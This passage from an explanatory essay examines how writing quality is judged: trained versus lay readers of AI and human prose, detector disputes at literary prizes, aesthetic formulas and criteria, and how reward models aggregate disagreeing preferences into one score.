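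The headline results in the paper are odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than these percentages. For trained readers' judgements of style after fine-tuning, the ratio is 8.16. It divides the odds that a reader chose the AI passage by the odds that a reader chose the human one. If $p$ is the share choosing the AI passage, this is

$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

With $p$ at 0.741, readers chose the AI passage about 2.9 times as often as the human one, and squaring that ratio gives the 8.16. For quality, the square root of 1.87 is about 1.4, so trained readers chose the AI passage about 1.4 times as often as the human one.

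### What were the trained readers responding to?

The trained readers agreed with each other far more than the lay readers did. When they judged the quality of passages written from instructions alone, kappa was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for lay readers. For passages written after fine-tuning, it was 0.67 and 0.12. The 69.9 per cent for lay readers is therefore an average of very different choices.

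The trained readers' explanations suggest that they saw something. In one AI passage, a man comes out to his family, and the following weeks stretch like an overcooked spaghetti noodle. Two of the three trained readers independently objected to this simile. Two also picked out a comparison between email subject lines and tarot cards, and one of them asked why another image had technicolor "unspooling". Any reader can read these phrases and judge whether the objections are fair.

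But trained readers may also have recognised machine prose and disliked it for that reason. The AI-text detector Pangram identified 97 per cent of the passages models wrote from instructions, and trained readers chose passages less often as their detector scores rose. Lay readers did not penalise high-scoring passages. The density of clichés accounted for only about 16 per cent of the link between detector scores and trained readers' choices, so most of it remains unexplained.

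Fine-tuning helps to separate these possibilities. Pangram detected only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned passages, and the trained readers slightly preferred them to their colleagues' work. If the readers had been defending their profession's status, they could have done so only when they recognised a passage as machine-written. Their choices fit perception or a shared convention better. The experiment can't distinguish between those two, because the readers and the human writers were the same 28 people and came from similar programmes. Readers trained in Lagos or Lahore might have agreed with one another just as much but preferred different passages.

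### Limits of the experiment, and attempts to repeat it

A passage of 450 words can't show whether a writer can build a plot or make an ending follow from what came before. The human writers were also paid to imitate other authors rather than to write their own best work. A fine-tuned model had trained on everything an author had published, while the writers had 20 extracts and whatever they had read before. The experiment measured skill in imitation, and a writer who imitates Margaret Atwood poorly might still write a good story of their own.

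Chakrabarty and colleagues also used GPT-4o to correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages, and they regenerated any passage that left out content or copied the author's words. They describe no such clean-up for the human passages, one of which contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". Readers made 2,160 judgements of quality in the fine-tuned condition, but these covered only 30 AI passages, one per author. The statistics allow for repeated judgements by the same reader but not for the small number of passages, so another 30 might give a noticeably different result.

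*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports similar preferences, but apparently from the same experiment with fewer lay readers, so it isn't an independent replication. It found no significant difference between trained judges and lay readers after fine-tuning. With 516 lay readers, the difference became significant because lay readers favoured the fine-tuned text by a wider margin. In a *New York Times* quiz in March 2026, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. These readers had chosen to take a quiz about AI writing, and the results weren't broken down by training.

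No one appears to have repeated the full experiment with the models of late 2026. Those models may well write better than GPT-4o, but they still have recognisable habits. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the company behind a story or article. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon correctly identified the company behind 98 per cent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. So trained readers may still object to the style, but only a new experiment would show whether they do.

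### Disputes over two literary prizes

In 2026, critics alleged that AI had written prizewinning stories. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize received 7,806 entries, which readers and judges cut to 200, then 25, then five regional winners, according to The Free Press's *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026). After the magazine *Granta* published the five in May, some readers thought one sounded machine-written. The AI detector Pangram rated that story and one other as entirely AI-generated, and a third story as partly AI-generated.

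The writer of the first story denied the allegation and said he dictates most of his work to his phone. The writer of the story that Pangram rated as partly AI-generated also denied it, The Indian Express reported. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spoke to all five winners about their writing process and examined their notes and dated drafts. It said it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories", according to The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026), and later gave the overall prize to the writer of the first story. *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize. The foundation has since delayed the next competition until January 2027 to review its rules, as The Indian Express' *AI scandal fallout* (2026) reports.

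In October an article in *The Atlantic* made a similar allegation about the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing. The organisers interviewed the writer, the judges and the original publisher, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the drafts. In November the organisers announced in The Caine Prize's *Press* that they had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood. They described four drafts, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing. From 2027 they will ask for declarations about AI use and publish a complaints procedure.

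Both organisers concluded that a detector can't establish who wrote a story. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, adds that detectors are biased against writers of non-standard English. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 150 human passages in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, but those writers had all studied in the United States. A Pangram scientist said that the company had found no false flags among earlier Commonwealth winners, which is some evidence that the detector doesn't just misread Commonwealth prose. But if the prize ran a detector on all 7,806 entries, an error rate of one human story in a thousand would mean wrongly flagging about eight writers. The detector would also miss most text from fine-tuned models, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a person wrote the story.

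These disputes are about authorship and don't show that the judges were wrong about the stories' merit. At least seven people read each winning Commonwealth story, and their job was to choose good fiction, not to investigate how the writers produced it. Someone who thought less of a story after the accusation may have looked harder and found real faults, or the accusation may have lowered the story's status even though its words had not changed. A judge could check which happened by comparing her notes from before and after the accusation.

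### Which judges for which purpose?

To find out whether a story will sell, a publisher should ask many people who resemble the likely buyers, and shouldn't worry if they disagree. An editor who wants to improve the story will learn more from a few trained readers who give reasons, because the writer can check each objection against the text. Prize organisers need several experts with different backgrounds, who judge independently without seeing names and occasionally receive the same entry twice. If the rules require a human author, the organisers also have to look at drafts, because people who judge prose well can't necessarily tell whether a human wrote it. Someone who only wants something to read could follow a critic whose recommendations they have usually enjoyed.

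A developer who collects ratings to train a model has to make the same choice, and it can reverse what the model learns to prefer. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on the lay readers' choices would have learned to rate GPT-4o's unassisted prose above the trained writers' prose, while one trained on the trained readers' choices would have learned the opposite.

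## Can good work be captured in a formula or a list of criteria?

A developer could avoid choosing between trained and lay readers by scoring the work itself. If good endings share features that a program can check, nobody needs to ask Ruth or Dev. If a program can't check those features, the developer might describe them in plain words and have a judge look for them.

### Birkhoff's formula

The best-known formula for beauty came from an American mathematician. George David Birkhoff (1933), in *Aesthetic Measure*, divided the order in an object by its complexity:

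$$M = \frac{O}{C}$$

Birkhoff reasoned that more complex objects take more effort to perceive. A feeling of value rewards the effort, and the viewer realises that the object has some harmony, symmetry or order. Because order in a vase differs from order in a melody, he defined $O$ and $C$ separately for each class of object. He covered polygons, ornaments, vases, music and poetry, but scored only their form. Such a formula might score the rhythm of the ornate ending, but not what the ending reveals about the father.

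Polygons are the simplest case. Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, sets out the formula for them:

$$M = \frac{V + E + R + HV - F}{C}$$

$C$ is the number of straight lines on which the sides lie. $V$ is 1 if the left half mirrors the right half and 0 if not. $E$ measures balance, from −1 to 1. $R$ measures rotational symmetry, up to 3. $HV$ is 2 if every side lies along a grid of horizontal and vertical lines, and 1 or 0 if the fit is worse. $F$ subtracts up to 2 points for faults such as very sharp angles.

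The sides of an upright square lie on four lines, so $C$ is 4. The square has mirror symmetry and balance, which earn 1 each. It looks the same after each of four quarter turns, and $R$ is half that number, or 2. It fits the grid perfectly, which earns another 2, and it has no faults:

$$M = \frac{1 + 1 + 2 + 2 - 0}{4} = 1.5$$

A rectangle scores 1.25, an equilateral triangle about 1.17 and a six-pointed star 1. No polygon scores higher than the square. The numerator never exceeds 7, so a shape with five or more lines scores at most 1.4, and the other shapes with three or four lines also score lower than the square. Birkhoff called the square "the best of all possible polygonal forms", but added that such mathematics "becomes a mere game if carried too far".

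Birkhoff's arithmetic is procedurally objective, but the square's first place depends on the terms and weights he chose. He gave no points for parallel sides or for symmetry between top and bottom. If he had also left out the grid, the square would score 1 and the triangle, which gets nothing from the grid, would rank first with 1.17.

His rankings could still have been right if people's responses had matched them, but Douchová reports that psychologists who asked volunteers which shapes they preferred usually found that they didn't. Science News' *From the January 9, 1937, issue* (1937) had assured readers of the opposite. Douchová also reports that Harold McWhinnie, who reviewed the research in 1968, objected that the psychologists had measured which shapes people preferred, not which they judged better. Ines would approve of the distinction, but it is a weak defence of Birkhoff, who had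 described $M$ as a feeling of value. If most viewers don't have the feeling, the formula needs some other evidence that it measures quality.

Music seemed to support Birkhoff's formula, since he found that no good melody had a low score and no poor one a high score. Garabedian, reviewing *Aesthetic Measure* (1934), thought that the chapters on harmony and melody merely justified rules that textbooks had already drawn from the great composers. A formula built from such rules will give high scores to music like theirs. The formula also ignored rests, although the silences in Beethoven's Fifth Symphony are among its most stirring moments.

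Birkhoff himself suspected that knowing the exact relations in an object slightly spoils the pleasure, because people most enjoy the relations they feel intuitively. Critics, too, can often tell intuitively that something works before they can say why, and the philosopher Frank Sibley argued that no list of features could ever replace that judgment.

### Why a description doesn't settle the matter

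Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, distinguished remarks about art that require taste from those that don't. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can see that the plain ending has fifteen words and three verbs, but it takes taste to see that it is restrained, or lifeless. Sibley used "taste" to mean an ability to notice things, not a set of likes and dislikes. He called words such as "delicate", "balanced" and "sentimental" aesthetic terms because people need taste to apply them.

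Aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. A vase may be delicate because of its pale colour and gentle curves, and a good critic can often point to the features responsible. But Sibley argued that no set of ordinary features guarantees an aesthetic quality.

Sibley compared aesthetic terms with two other kinds of word. "Square" has strict conditions, since anything with four equal sides and four right angles is a square. "Intelligent" is looser, because no single ability is essential. Still, being good at chess can count only towards intelligence, and anyone with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent. "Delicate" doesn't have even these looser conditions. A vase with every feature typical of delicacy may turn out to be insipid, because pale colours and slim lines are typical of insipid things too. Some features aren't typical of any particular aesthetic quality, such as regular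 metre, which makes one poem powerful and another monotonous.

Ruth and Dev agree that the plain ending is short, unadorned and made of three physical actions, but Ruth calls it restrained and Dev calls it flat. Listing more features like these would not show which of them is right.

Sibley allowed that ordinary features can rule out an aesthetic term. For example, a painting of only pale blue and pale grey bars on a fawn ground can't be garish. A checklist might therefore be useful for rejecting work, even if it could never establish that work was good.

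The argument rests on examples, and it is hard to prove that nobody will ever find a sufficient list. Two copies of the ornate ending, read in the same setting, can't differ in how overwritten they are, so the words do determine the quality in some way. Sibley argues that people don't get from the words to the quality by applying a rule, but there could still be a very complicated rule that nobody could state, and a machine might learn it from examples.

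### Do some merits always count?

The American philosopher of art Monroe Beardsley defended general criteria in "On the Generality of Critical Reasons" (1962), arguing that unity, complexity and intensity always count in a work's favour. Other features count only when they contribute to one of these. On his view, regular metre might help to unify one poem but reduce the intensity of another, which would explain Sibley's example. Beardsley counts complexity as a merit, unlike Birkhoff, whose formula divides by it.

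Sibley himself later accepted general criteria of a kind. In *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic* (Sibley, 2001; first published in 1965), he had already separated aesthetic judgements, such as "it is graceful", from verdicts, such as "it is good". In "General Criteria and Reasons in Aesthetics" (1983), he argued that grace, wit and elegance are merits in themselves. A critic can praise a play for its wit without further explanation, but a critic who calls its wit a fault must explain why. The jokes may weaken a tragedy, for example, so wit can make a particular work worse even though it is a merit in itself.

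This reply defends using a list of criteria, but not simply adding up points for each one. A marking scheme that gave a point for wit would reward a joke in the last line of the story about the dead father. The criteria on Beardsley's and Sibley's lists are also mostly aesthetic terms, so applying them requires taste. Philosophers can't settle from examples how much of people's taste such a list would capture, but researchers can estimate it by testing how well a list predicts people's choices.

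### Programs, criteria and a trained model

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, ran this test with a collection of 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They defined 42 prediction tasks, but their main comparisons use only the 28 results for which they had a complete set of models. About 16 million of the judgements are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest are totals, such as the number of likes on a post.

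The researchers used choices that people had already made, rather than asking anyone to compare texts. Editors had put an article on the homepage, a conference had accepted a paper, or readers had upvoted a story. For each task, the researchers compared three ways of predicting the choice from the text.

The simplest method uses only programs, which can count words, check the form of a text or run code. The next adds stated criteria, which a language-model judge scores. The "full model" is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, which the researchers trained on the texts and people's choices. One version received only the text as input and another also received the criteria scores. The researchers report whichever did better.

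The researchers put most of their work into giving the criteria a fair chance. They used four automated methods to find criteria. In one, they gave a language model texts with their outcomes and had it propose what distinguished the successful ones, then showed it the examples it had got wrong and had it try again. They also drew on a bank of 53,413 criteria from sources such as online rubrics and professional guidance. For stories, the most useful criteria included some that Ruth might well list herself: rhythm that holds when the story is read aloud, deliberate contrasts of image and tone, and small tensions that keep the reader going.

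### What the criteria missed

The stories came from WritingPrompts, a forum on Reddit where people reply to a prompt with a short piece of fiction. Half of the 96,080 stories counted as successful by upvotes and half did not. Spangher and colleagues measured each predictor by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one successful story $x^+$ and one unsuccessful story $x^-$ at random. The AUC is the probability that the predictor gives the successful story the higher score $s$, with a tie counting as half:

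$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big)$$

The score is roughly how often a method puts a random pair of stories in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. For story upvotes, programs alone scored 0.609, programs and criteria together scored 0.665, and the full model scored 0.792.

The articulability gap is the difference between the full model and the criteria, here 0.127. The researchers also express the result as a share. They subtract 0.5 from each figure, because guessing would achieve that much, and divide:

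$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 57\%$$

The criteria therefore captured 57 per cent of what the full model could predict. This is not the same as 57 per cent of readers' taste, because the full model got about one pair in five wrong, and nobody knows how many of those pairs were predictable.

More criteria would hardly have helped. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that it would level off at 0.668. They also built separate lists for different kinds of story, since a good horror story and a good comic one may have little in common, but this left the gap almost unchanged.

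### Are the extra points taste or formatting?

The full model can learn anything that predicts upvotes, including cues unrelated to quality. Spangher and colleagues identified 70 of these cues for stories, such as many blank lines, very short paragraphs and a lot of dialogue punctuation. When they subtracted the part of the full model's score that these cues could predict, the AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737.

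Measured against the lower figure, the articulable share is about 70 per cent (0.165/0.237), and the gap remains but shrinks from 0.127 to 0.072. The headline figure of 57 per cent depends on giving the full model credit for the cues.

The true figure could lie between the two, because subtracting the cues also removes any real quality that goes along with them. If better writers on the forum use shorter paragraphs, the correction penalises the full model for recognising better writing. Even subtracting shuffled, meaningless cues lowered the AUC by 0.008. The researchers therefore prefer to start with a predictor that has both the criteria and the 70 cues, then add the full model. This raised the AUC by 0.099.

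Somebody also has to decide which cues are irrelevant. A language model made the final decision, based on whether each feature reflected the quality of the work or only how it was collected, selected or presented. Dev could object that short paragraphs and line breaks control the pace of a story, so a reader who responds to them is responding to the writing.

The researchers applied the correction to 13 tasks, and in ten of them the full model no longer did better than the criteria. They argue that these ten results are uninformative because the correction is deliberately harsh on the full model. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for a gap is much stronger for some tasks than for others. Stories and academic citations still had clear gaps after the correction.

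### Best-of lists, jokes and mathematics

The table shows some of the results before the correction for irrelevant cues. The column for criteria includes the programs as well.

| Choice to predict | Programs | Criteria | Full model | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Place on a best-of list of very short fiction | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | no gap |
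| Joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Mathematics answer accepted by the asker | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Research paper accepted by a conference | – | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Research paper highly cited | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |

The best-of list is the Wigleaf Top 50, an expert selection of very short stories. The criteria predicted its choices slightly better than the full model did, so there was no gap. This is weak evidence that experts can explain their taste better than crowds can, because neither predictor did much better than guessing and there were only 404 selected stories to learn from. The full model may have missed the editors' taste altogether, including any part they couldn't put into words. Experts who choose winners may still rely more than crowds do on reasons they can defend.

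Across the 28 results, expert selections had the smallest gaps and popular votes the largest, and the gap tended to be wider when more people took part in a decision. Spangher and colleagues suggest that large groups develop shared norms that are hard to state. Popularity effects could contribute too, because early votes attract later ones, and a model might learn to recognise the kind of story that people post quickly. The types of choice also came from different websites and institutions, so the comparison can't establish that the number of judges caused the difference.

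Criteria about the mechanics of comedy, such as misdirection followed by a reveal, did well on their own, which surprised the researchers because they had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. A criterion about how likely a joke was to go viral also did well. It is easy to state but explains little, because it comes close to asking the judge to predict the upvotes. A human reader might not know how to apply it, but a language model that has read many jokes could make a good guess. How much of a preference can be put into words therefore depends on who, or what, has to apply those words.

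The gap in mathematics is less strange than it sounds. Preference doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but it can affect which answers people on a question-and-answer site vote for or accept, and the researchers were predicting those choices. Programs that checked correctness barely predicted acceptance, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Someone who asks for help may choose between several correct answers and accept the one they can follow. The criteria that predicted acceptance best included a brief, clear argument without jumps. But after the correction for irrelevant cues, the full model did worse than the criteria on both votes and acceptances, so the gap in mathematics is much less certain than the gap in fiction.

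### What happens when the criteria choose

The gap in prediction also affected which texts each method ranked first. Spangher and colleagues looked at groups of texts written in reply to the same prompt or question, and compared each method's top-ranked text with the one people had chosen. For stories, the full model's top-ranked text was a popular choice 6 percentage points more often than the criteria's, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 11 points. When the two methods disagreed, readers' choices matched the full model's about three times for every two times they matched the criteria's. For citations, the ratio was more than four to one.

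The full model had an advantage because it learned from the same kind of votes it then had to predict. The result still shows that someone who picks stories by the criteria alone will sometimes pass over one that readers prefer.

The researchers then had three language models write new texts under six sets of instructions, which produced 18 candidates for each prompt. They added texts by people and ranked the whole pool with both methods. On average, the text ranked highest by the full model stood at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the text ranked highest by the criteria stood at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. Choosing by either method therefore lost some of what the other rewards, but the loss was greater when choosing by the criteria.

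One prompt asked for a story about a necromancer. The story that scored highest on the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. It got top marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model gave its highest score to a quiet first-person account with no dialogue, which got top marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff. Each method ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22.

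Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They conclude that relying on stated criteria loses unstated preferences. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because no person judged the new stories and so neither ranking had an independent check. Some asymmetry was also to be expected, since the full model could take account of most of what the criteria measured, but the criteria didn't cover what only the full model had learned. A developer who uses a rubric as a reward has reason to worry about what it leaves out, but this experiment doesn't show how much a model would lose in training, because nobody trained one to raise either score.

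### Is the rest tacit knowledge?

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Such knowledge is called tacit. People can recognise a face or keep a bicycle upright without being able to explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins later described a collective kind, which belongs to a group and which people learn by taking part in its life. He and the philosopher Martin Kusch gave the example of writing a genuine love letter. Letters written to any fixed recipe would soon sound insincere, and people would have to find new ways to write them.

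Written rules often depend on knowledge like this, even in a food-safety code, which is much less vague than a criterion like "the rhythm holds". In a study that Spangher and colleagues cite, food-safety inspectors who applied the same code to identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Adding more rules didn't help, but having the inspectors review each other's work did.

The articulability gap may reflect tacit knowledge, but Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. They showed only that a trained model predicts something the criteria don't, and then tried to rule out other explanations. The most serious is that a better judge could predict more from the same criteria. By extrapolating from judges of different sizes, they estimated that an ideal judge would raise the AUC of the criteria by at most 0.031 on any task, which would close less than half of even the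 smaller gap for stories. But this is an extrapolation, and a much stronger model might get more out of a criterion about subtext than the tested judges did. They also didn't ask any experts to write criteria, and an experienced editor might think of something that the automated search missed.

Two people who looked at texts with large gaps could often name what those texts had in common. In 62 per cent of them, they pointed to something in the text itself, most often clear writing or a twist. In another 22 per cent, they pointed to how the text compared with others, usually that it was original. So it seems people can put this knowledge into words. But a judge who reads one story at a time can't tell whether many others have used the same idea, while the full model had read thousands of stories from the forum and might have learned what was common there. When the researchers tried to turn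 such observations into new criteria, they still closed at most 0.025 of the gap, so naming a quality is apparently easier than describing it well enough for a judge to find it.

Upvotes on Reddit record what passing readers enjoyed enough to click on, and the trained readers who disliked GPT-4o's prose might dislike many of the winners too. If Ruth's criteria failed to predict the votes, she could reply that the voters were wrong. A list of criteria can fail to predict a group's choices and still be a good account of literary merit.

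The results neither refute Sibley nor prove him right. He denied that any set of ordinary features guarantees an aesthetic quality, whereas a predictor only needs to be right more often than chance. Many of the criteria are also aesthetic terms in his sense, so the programs come closer to testing his claim than the criteria do, and the programs did worst on stories. The full model fits his view rather well. Its only input is the text, which suggests that readers' responses depend on the words in a way that a machine can partly learn. It is also a formula in a sense, like Birkhoff's, but it has about eight billion adjustable numbers instead of five terms, and nobody can read it as a set of reasons.

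Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap for a task before relying on written criteria. Clear instructions and a rubric are probably enough when the gap is small. When it is large, they suggest finding better ways to learn from people or leaving the decision to them. Measuring the gap takes a large record of past choices, and a developer who has one could instead train a model on it. The model would probably predict readers' choices better than a rubric would. But if the model rated the ornate ending higher, the developer might not be able to tell whether this was because of the simile or just the number of commas.

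## What is lost when many people's preferences become one score?

To train a reward model, a developer has to turn many people's choices between pairs of outputs into a single set of scores.

### One scale for everyone

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a score $r$ and a strength $e^{r}$, and assumes that an output's chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength:

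$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$ gives the form on the right, which is the logistic function of $r(A) - r(B)$, so only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, each ending wins half the time. An ending with a lead of 1.1 wins 75 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 2.2 wins 90 per cent.

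The developer then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. In practice, training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all the records:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the output a person chose and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. If 75 of 100 readers choose the plain ending, the best fit scores it higher than the other ending by ln(75/25), or about 1.1. In a reward model, a neural network computes the score $r$ from the text.

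The formula has no term for the reader, so when Ruth picks the plain ending and Dev picks the ornate one, it treats them as one inconsistent person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user". The assumption does little harm if people disagree out of carelessness, since mistakes tend to cancel out, but it is wrong if their tastes differ.

### Mild majorities and strong minorities

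Suppose five readers rate two endings out of 10:

| Readers | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Three of them | 6 | 5 |
| The other two | 1 | 9 |
| Average of all five | 4.0 | 6.6 |

If the developer asks only which ending each reader prefers, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The fitted model scores A 0.41 higher than B, and training on that reward makes A more likely, even though B has a much higher average.

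The averages may prove little, since one reader's 9 may mean no more than another's 6. But the choices would have been the same if the two readers in the minority had rated A at 5 and B at 6, and A would then have had the higher average, by 5.6 to 5.4. No method that uses only the choices can identify the output with the higher average in both cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. Even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which output has the higher average if the records omit something that affected the choices. The paper calls this missing information hidden context, and it often includes who made each choice.

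One hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students. Training the chatbot on their choices makes it mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer pupils may never learn how they could afford college.

Ignoring how strongly people feel also has an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A reader can gain influence by rating every favourite 10 and everything else 1, whereas a comparison gives each person one vote.

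Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this loss of information can reduce average satisfaction. They assume that people choose more consistently when they care more. If people would pick the best possible output over the worst about 99 times in 100, and each makes only one comparison, then in the worst case no training method can achieve more than about 40 per cent of the best possible average satisfaction. The guarantee for the usual reward model is even worse, particularly when training also has to keep the policy close to its starting point, as it normally does. These limits are for the least favourable groups of users, and are a poor guide to the loss in a typical one.

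### When majorities go round in a circle

The other failure requires three endings, A, B and C. Suppose Ruth ranks them A, B, C, Dev ranks them B, C, A, and Ines ranks them C, A, B. Ruth and Ines prefer A to B, Ruth and Dev prefer B to C, and Dev and Ines prefer C to A. Each ending beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin.

Suppose most readers prefer ending A to ending B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, all by the same margin. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three endings the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. A developer who sees three equal scores can't tell whether readers were indifferent or had clear preferences that formed a cycle.

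### What the score ranks

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that when people disagree, a fitted reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count. An output's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other outputs.

The proof in Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, is short. In the best fit, the scores satisfy

$$\text{average over } B \text{ of } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}} = \text{Borda}(A)$$

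for every output $A$. The left side is the share of comparisons that the model expects $A$ to win, and the right side is the share it really wins. If they differed, moving $r(A)$ up or down would improve the fit. Since the expected share rises with $r(A)$, an output that really wins more often must have a higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every output, so a real reward model follows it only approximately.

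*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a paper on voting rules for AI training, shows how odd the outcome can be. In its example, five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red has the highest Borda count, the total number of individual comparisons a colour wins, with seven to blue's six and green's two. Blue would win if green, which nobody ranks first, were removed from the options.

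This also gives people a reason to lie. If the three who favour blue pretend to like red least, red's total falls to four and blue wins with six.

The outcome therefore depends on which outputs the developer compares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising one response's share of the comparison data from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, although nobody's taste has changed. Halpern and colleagues think language models are especially prone to this problem because they produce many near-copies of the same answer. If a model writes twenty versions of the ornate ending, comparisons of its outputs partly measure how endings do against ornate ones.

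Shirali and colleagues also show how a mediocre output can win. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1. But when the medium summary is compared with either of the others, two of the three kinds of reader prefer it, so it has the highest Borda count. If readers choose less consistently when they value two summaries similarly, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the medium summary wins only 50.3 per cent of its comparisons. That lead is small, but Halpern and colleagues note that strong optimisation can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in what a model writes.

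This may help explain why chatbots' prose often seems bland. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the training loss itself, and not only deliberate safety training, can produce models that feel like "the safe average". The inoffensive choice doesn't always win, though. Of the five readers who rated A and B, two hated the winning ending.

### Do learned scores follow taste?

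*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test of whether reward models can recognise good writing when there are no obvious errors. Twenty language models wrote responses to prompts in 51 categories, from eulogies to science fiction. The researchers removed responses with serious grammatical or factual errors, and pairs with large differences in length. Eleven annotators, each trained for eight hours, scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response.

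Four standard reward models, which read a text and output a number, chose the better response 52.7 per cent of the time on average. The researchers compare this with the 95 per cent that reward models achieve on RewardBench, an older test of safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. They conclude from the gap that reward models mostly learn to detect errors.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weak because the two benchmarks contain different tasks. Measuring the effect of removing errors would require testing the same pairs with and without the errors. One of the four models was built to judge mathematics, and its English results match another model's in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying mistake. A third model got 62.6 per cent of the English pairs right, far more than chance would explain. The worst result, 18.2 per cent on Chinese poetry, may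 be two correct answers out of eleven, since almost all the scores in that column are multiples of one eleventh.

Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better. The three models of this kind averaged about 65 per cent across both languages. The paper's headline figure of 81.8 per cent is one model's result in English. Fourteen language-model judges averaged 53.9 per cent, though they date from 2025 and newer ones may do better.

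In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained reward models specifically on stories. They built 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs from WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that Spangher and colleagues also used. In each pair, they treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. They left out stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals. The winner also had to be the later post, so it couldn't have won by being visible for longer. Longer stories still won 65 per cent of the time, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

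The best models trained in LitBench agreed with the upvotes on 78 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 73 per cent for the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training a reward model to explain its reasoning before choosing reduced its accuracy to 72 per cent, whereas the models that reasoned did best on WritingPreferenceBench. So it isn't clear that reasoning helps in judging fiction. The effect may depend on which model's reasoning is used for training, which in LitBench was GPT-4.1's.

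Upvotes also reflect jokes, timing and an author's reputation, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge. A better test of their reward model is whether its rankings match the preferences of people who see no votes. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then compared the stories the model ranked best and worst. Crowdworkers preferred the top-ranked story only 56.4 per cent of the time. On five other tests of writing quality, most of which use edited machine text, the same model scored 66.8 per cent on one and between 47 and 54 per cent on the rest. It had learned a good deal about what this forum upvotes, but little of that carried over to other kinds of writing and other judges.

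### Scores for pictures

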